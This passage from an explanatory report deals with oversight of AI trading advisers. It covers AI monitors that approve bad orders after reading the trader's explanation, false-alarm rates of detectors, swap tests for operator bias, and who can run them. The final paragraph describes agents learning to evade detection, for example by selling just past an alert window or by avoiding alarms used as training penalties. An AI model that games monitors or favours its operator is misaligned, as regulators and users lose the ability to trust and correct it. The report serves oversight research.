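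Luo and colleagues also asked AI monitors to check 256 orders from that earlier run, half of which the simulator had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders when it saw only the rules, the trader's account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. Telling it to check the order independently reduced this to 2. The explanations made no clear difference to the other three monitors, but Claude Fable's result is a good reason to have a monitor judge an adviser's trades before it reads the adviser's explanation.

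### The problem of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly innocent records if manipulation is rare. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues showed AI monitors 900 simulated trading records, half of which belonged to manipulative patterns such as buying up a share together and then dumping it. Claude Fable found about 75% of the manipulative records, and about 75% of the records it flagged were manipulative. Since half the records were innocent, it must also have flagged about 25% of the innocent ones.

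The table also includes a simple statistical model that Luo and colleagues trained on 900 labelled examples. It found about 90% of the manipulative records and wrongly flagged about 10% of the innocent ones. At those rates, if only 100 of 10,000 records were manipulative, the model would correctly flag about 90 records and wrongly flag about 990.

| Detector | Manipulative records flagged | Innocent records flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
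|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 75 | About 2,500 | 3% |
| Simple statistical model | 90 | About 950 | 9% |

A regulator who treated every flag as proof would accuse at least ten innocent traders for each guilty one. Flags are still useful for deciding whom to investigate, because a flagged record is several times more likely than average to be manipulative.

Looking for repeated quick sales helps much more. Suppose honest advisers sell within five days after 10% of their recommendations, and scalpers do so after 90%. The regulator investigates anyone who sold that quickly after at least four of their last five recommendations. If each sale is independent, this rule flags about 92 of 100 scalpers and only about 5 of 9,900 honest advisers.

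In practice, some honest advisers trade quickly by habit, and this rule would flag nearly all of them. The regulator could then check whether they told readers about their quick sales and whether they also sell quickly when they haven't recommended anything.

Swap tests produce false alarms too. Someone who tests 20 unbiased models at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to look biased. Finke and Casper were testing seven companies at once, so they set a stricter standard.

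### Who could run the tests

Each method needs information that only some people have.

| Method | Regulator | Exchange | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading records | Yes, and can trace linked accounts | Partly, because it may not know who owns an account | Only for accounts it controls | Only if the holdings are public |
| Event study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some statistics |
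| Position-swap test | Yes, with access to the system | Only with access | Yes | Only a rough version |
| Selective silence | Yes | Yes, for public posts | Yes | Hard to do alone |
| Reading the reasoning | Only if the developer shares it | Usually not | Yes | Often only a summary |

A user could ask a chatbot the same question in two new conversations, once as someone who owns a share and once as someone betting against it. This would show whether the chatbot flatters its users, but not whether it favours its operator's position. To test that, somebody has to change the operator's position or the chatbot's instructions about it.

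Outside researchers can test the underlying model, as Betley and colleagues did, but the product people use may behave differently. In the giraffe experiment, adding the instructions Anthropic publishes for its chatbot cut the bias of two Claude models by more than half. A fair test therefore has to use the whole product, including its hidden instructions and access to account data.

Companies have little reason to allow outside testing. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that owners of recommendation systems rarely let outsiders study them, because the findings might embarrass the company. AFM proposes closer scrutiny for opaque trading systems and more predictable requirements for well-governed ones, which would give firms a reason to be more transparent. Trading agents seem a good place to start, because regulators can already demand trading records and could require a swap test before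 an agent both trades and publishes.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes audits before release from monitoring during use and investigations afterwards. Swap tests suit audits before release, but an agent that keeps learning from its profits could pass and later become biased. Its operator would have to repeat the test during use, and a regulator investigating afterwards would still need the trading records.

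An agent that keeps learning may also learn to avoid detection. In a pessimistic scenario imagined by AFM, trading systems work out which patterns trigger alerts. If a regulator investigated only sales within five days, an agent trained on profit after fines could learn to sell on the sixth. Similarly, if developers use a detector's alarms as a training penalty, the system may learn to avoid the alarms without giving better advice. Developers could guard against this by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to check the result.
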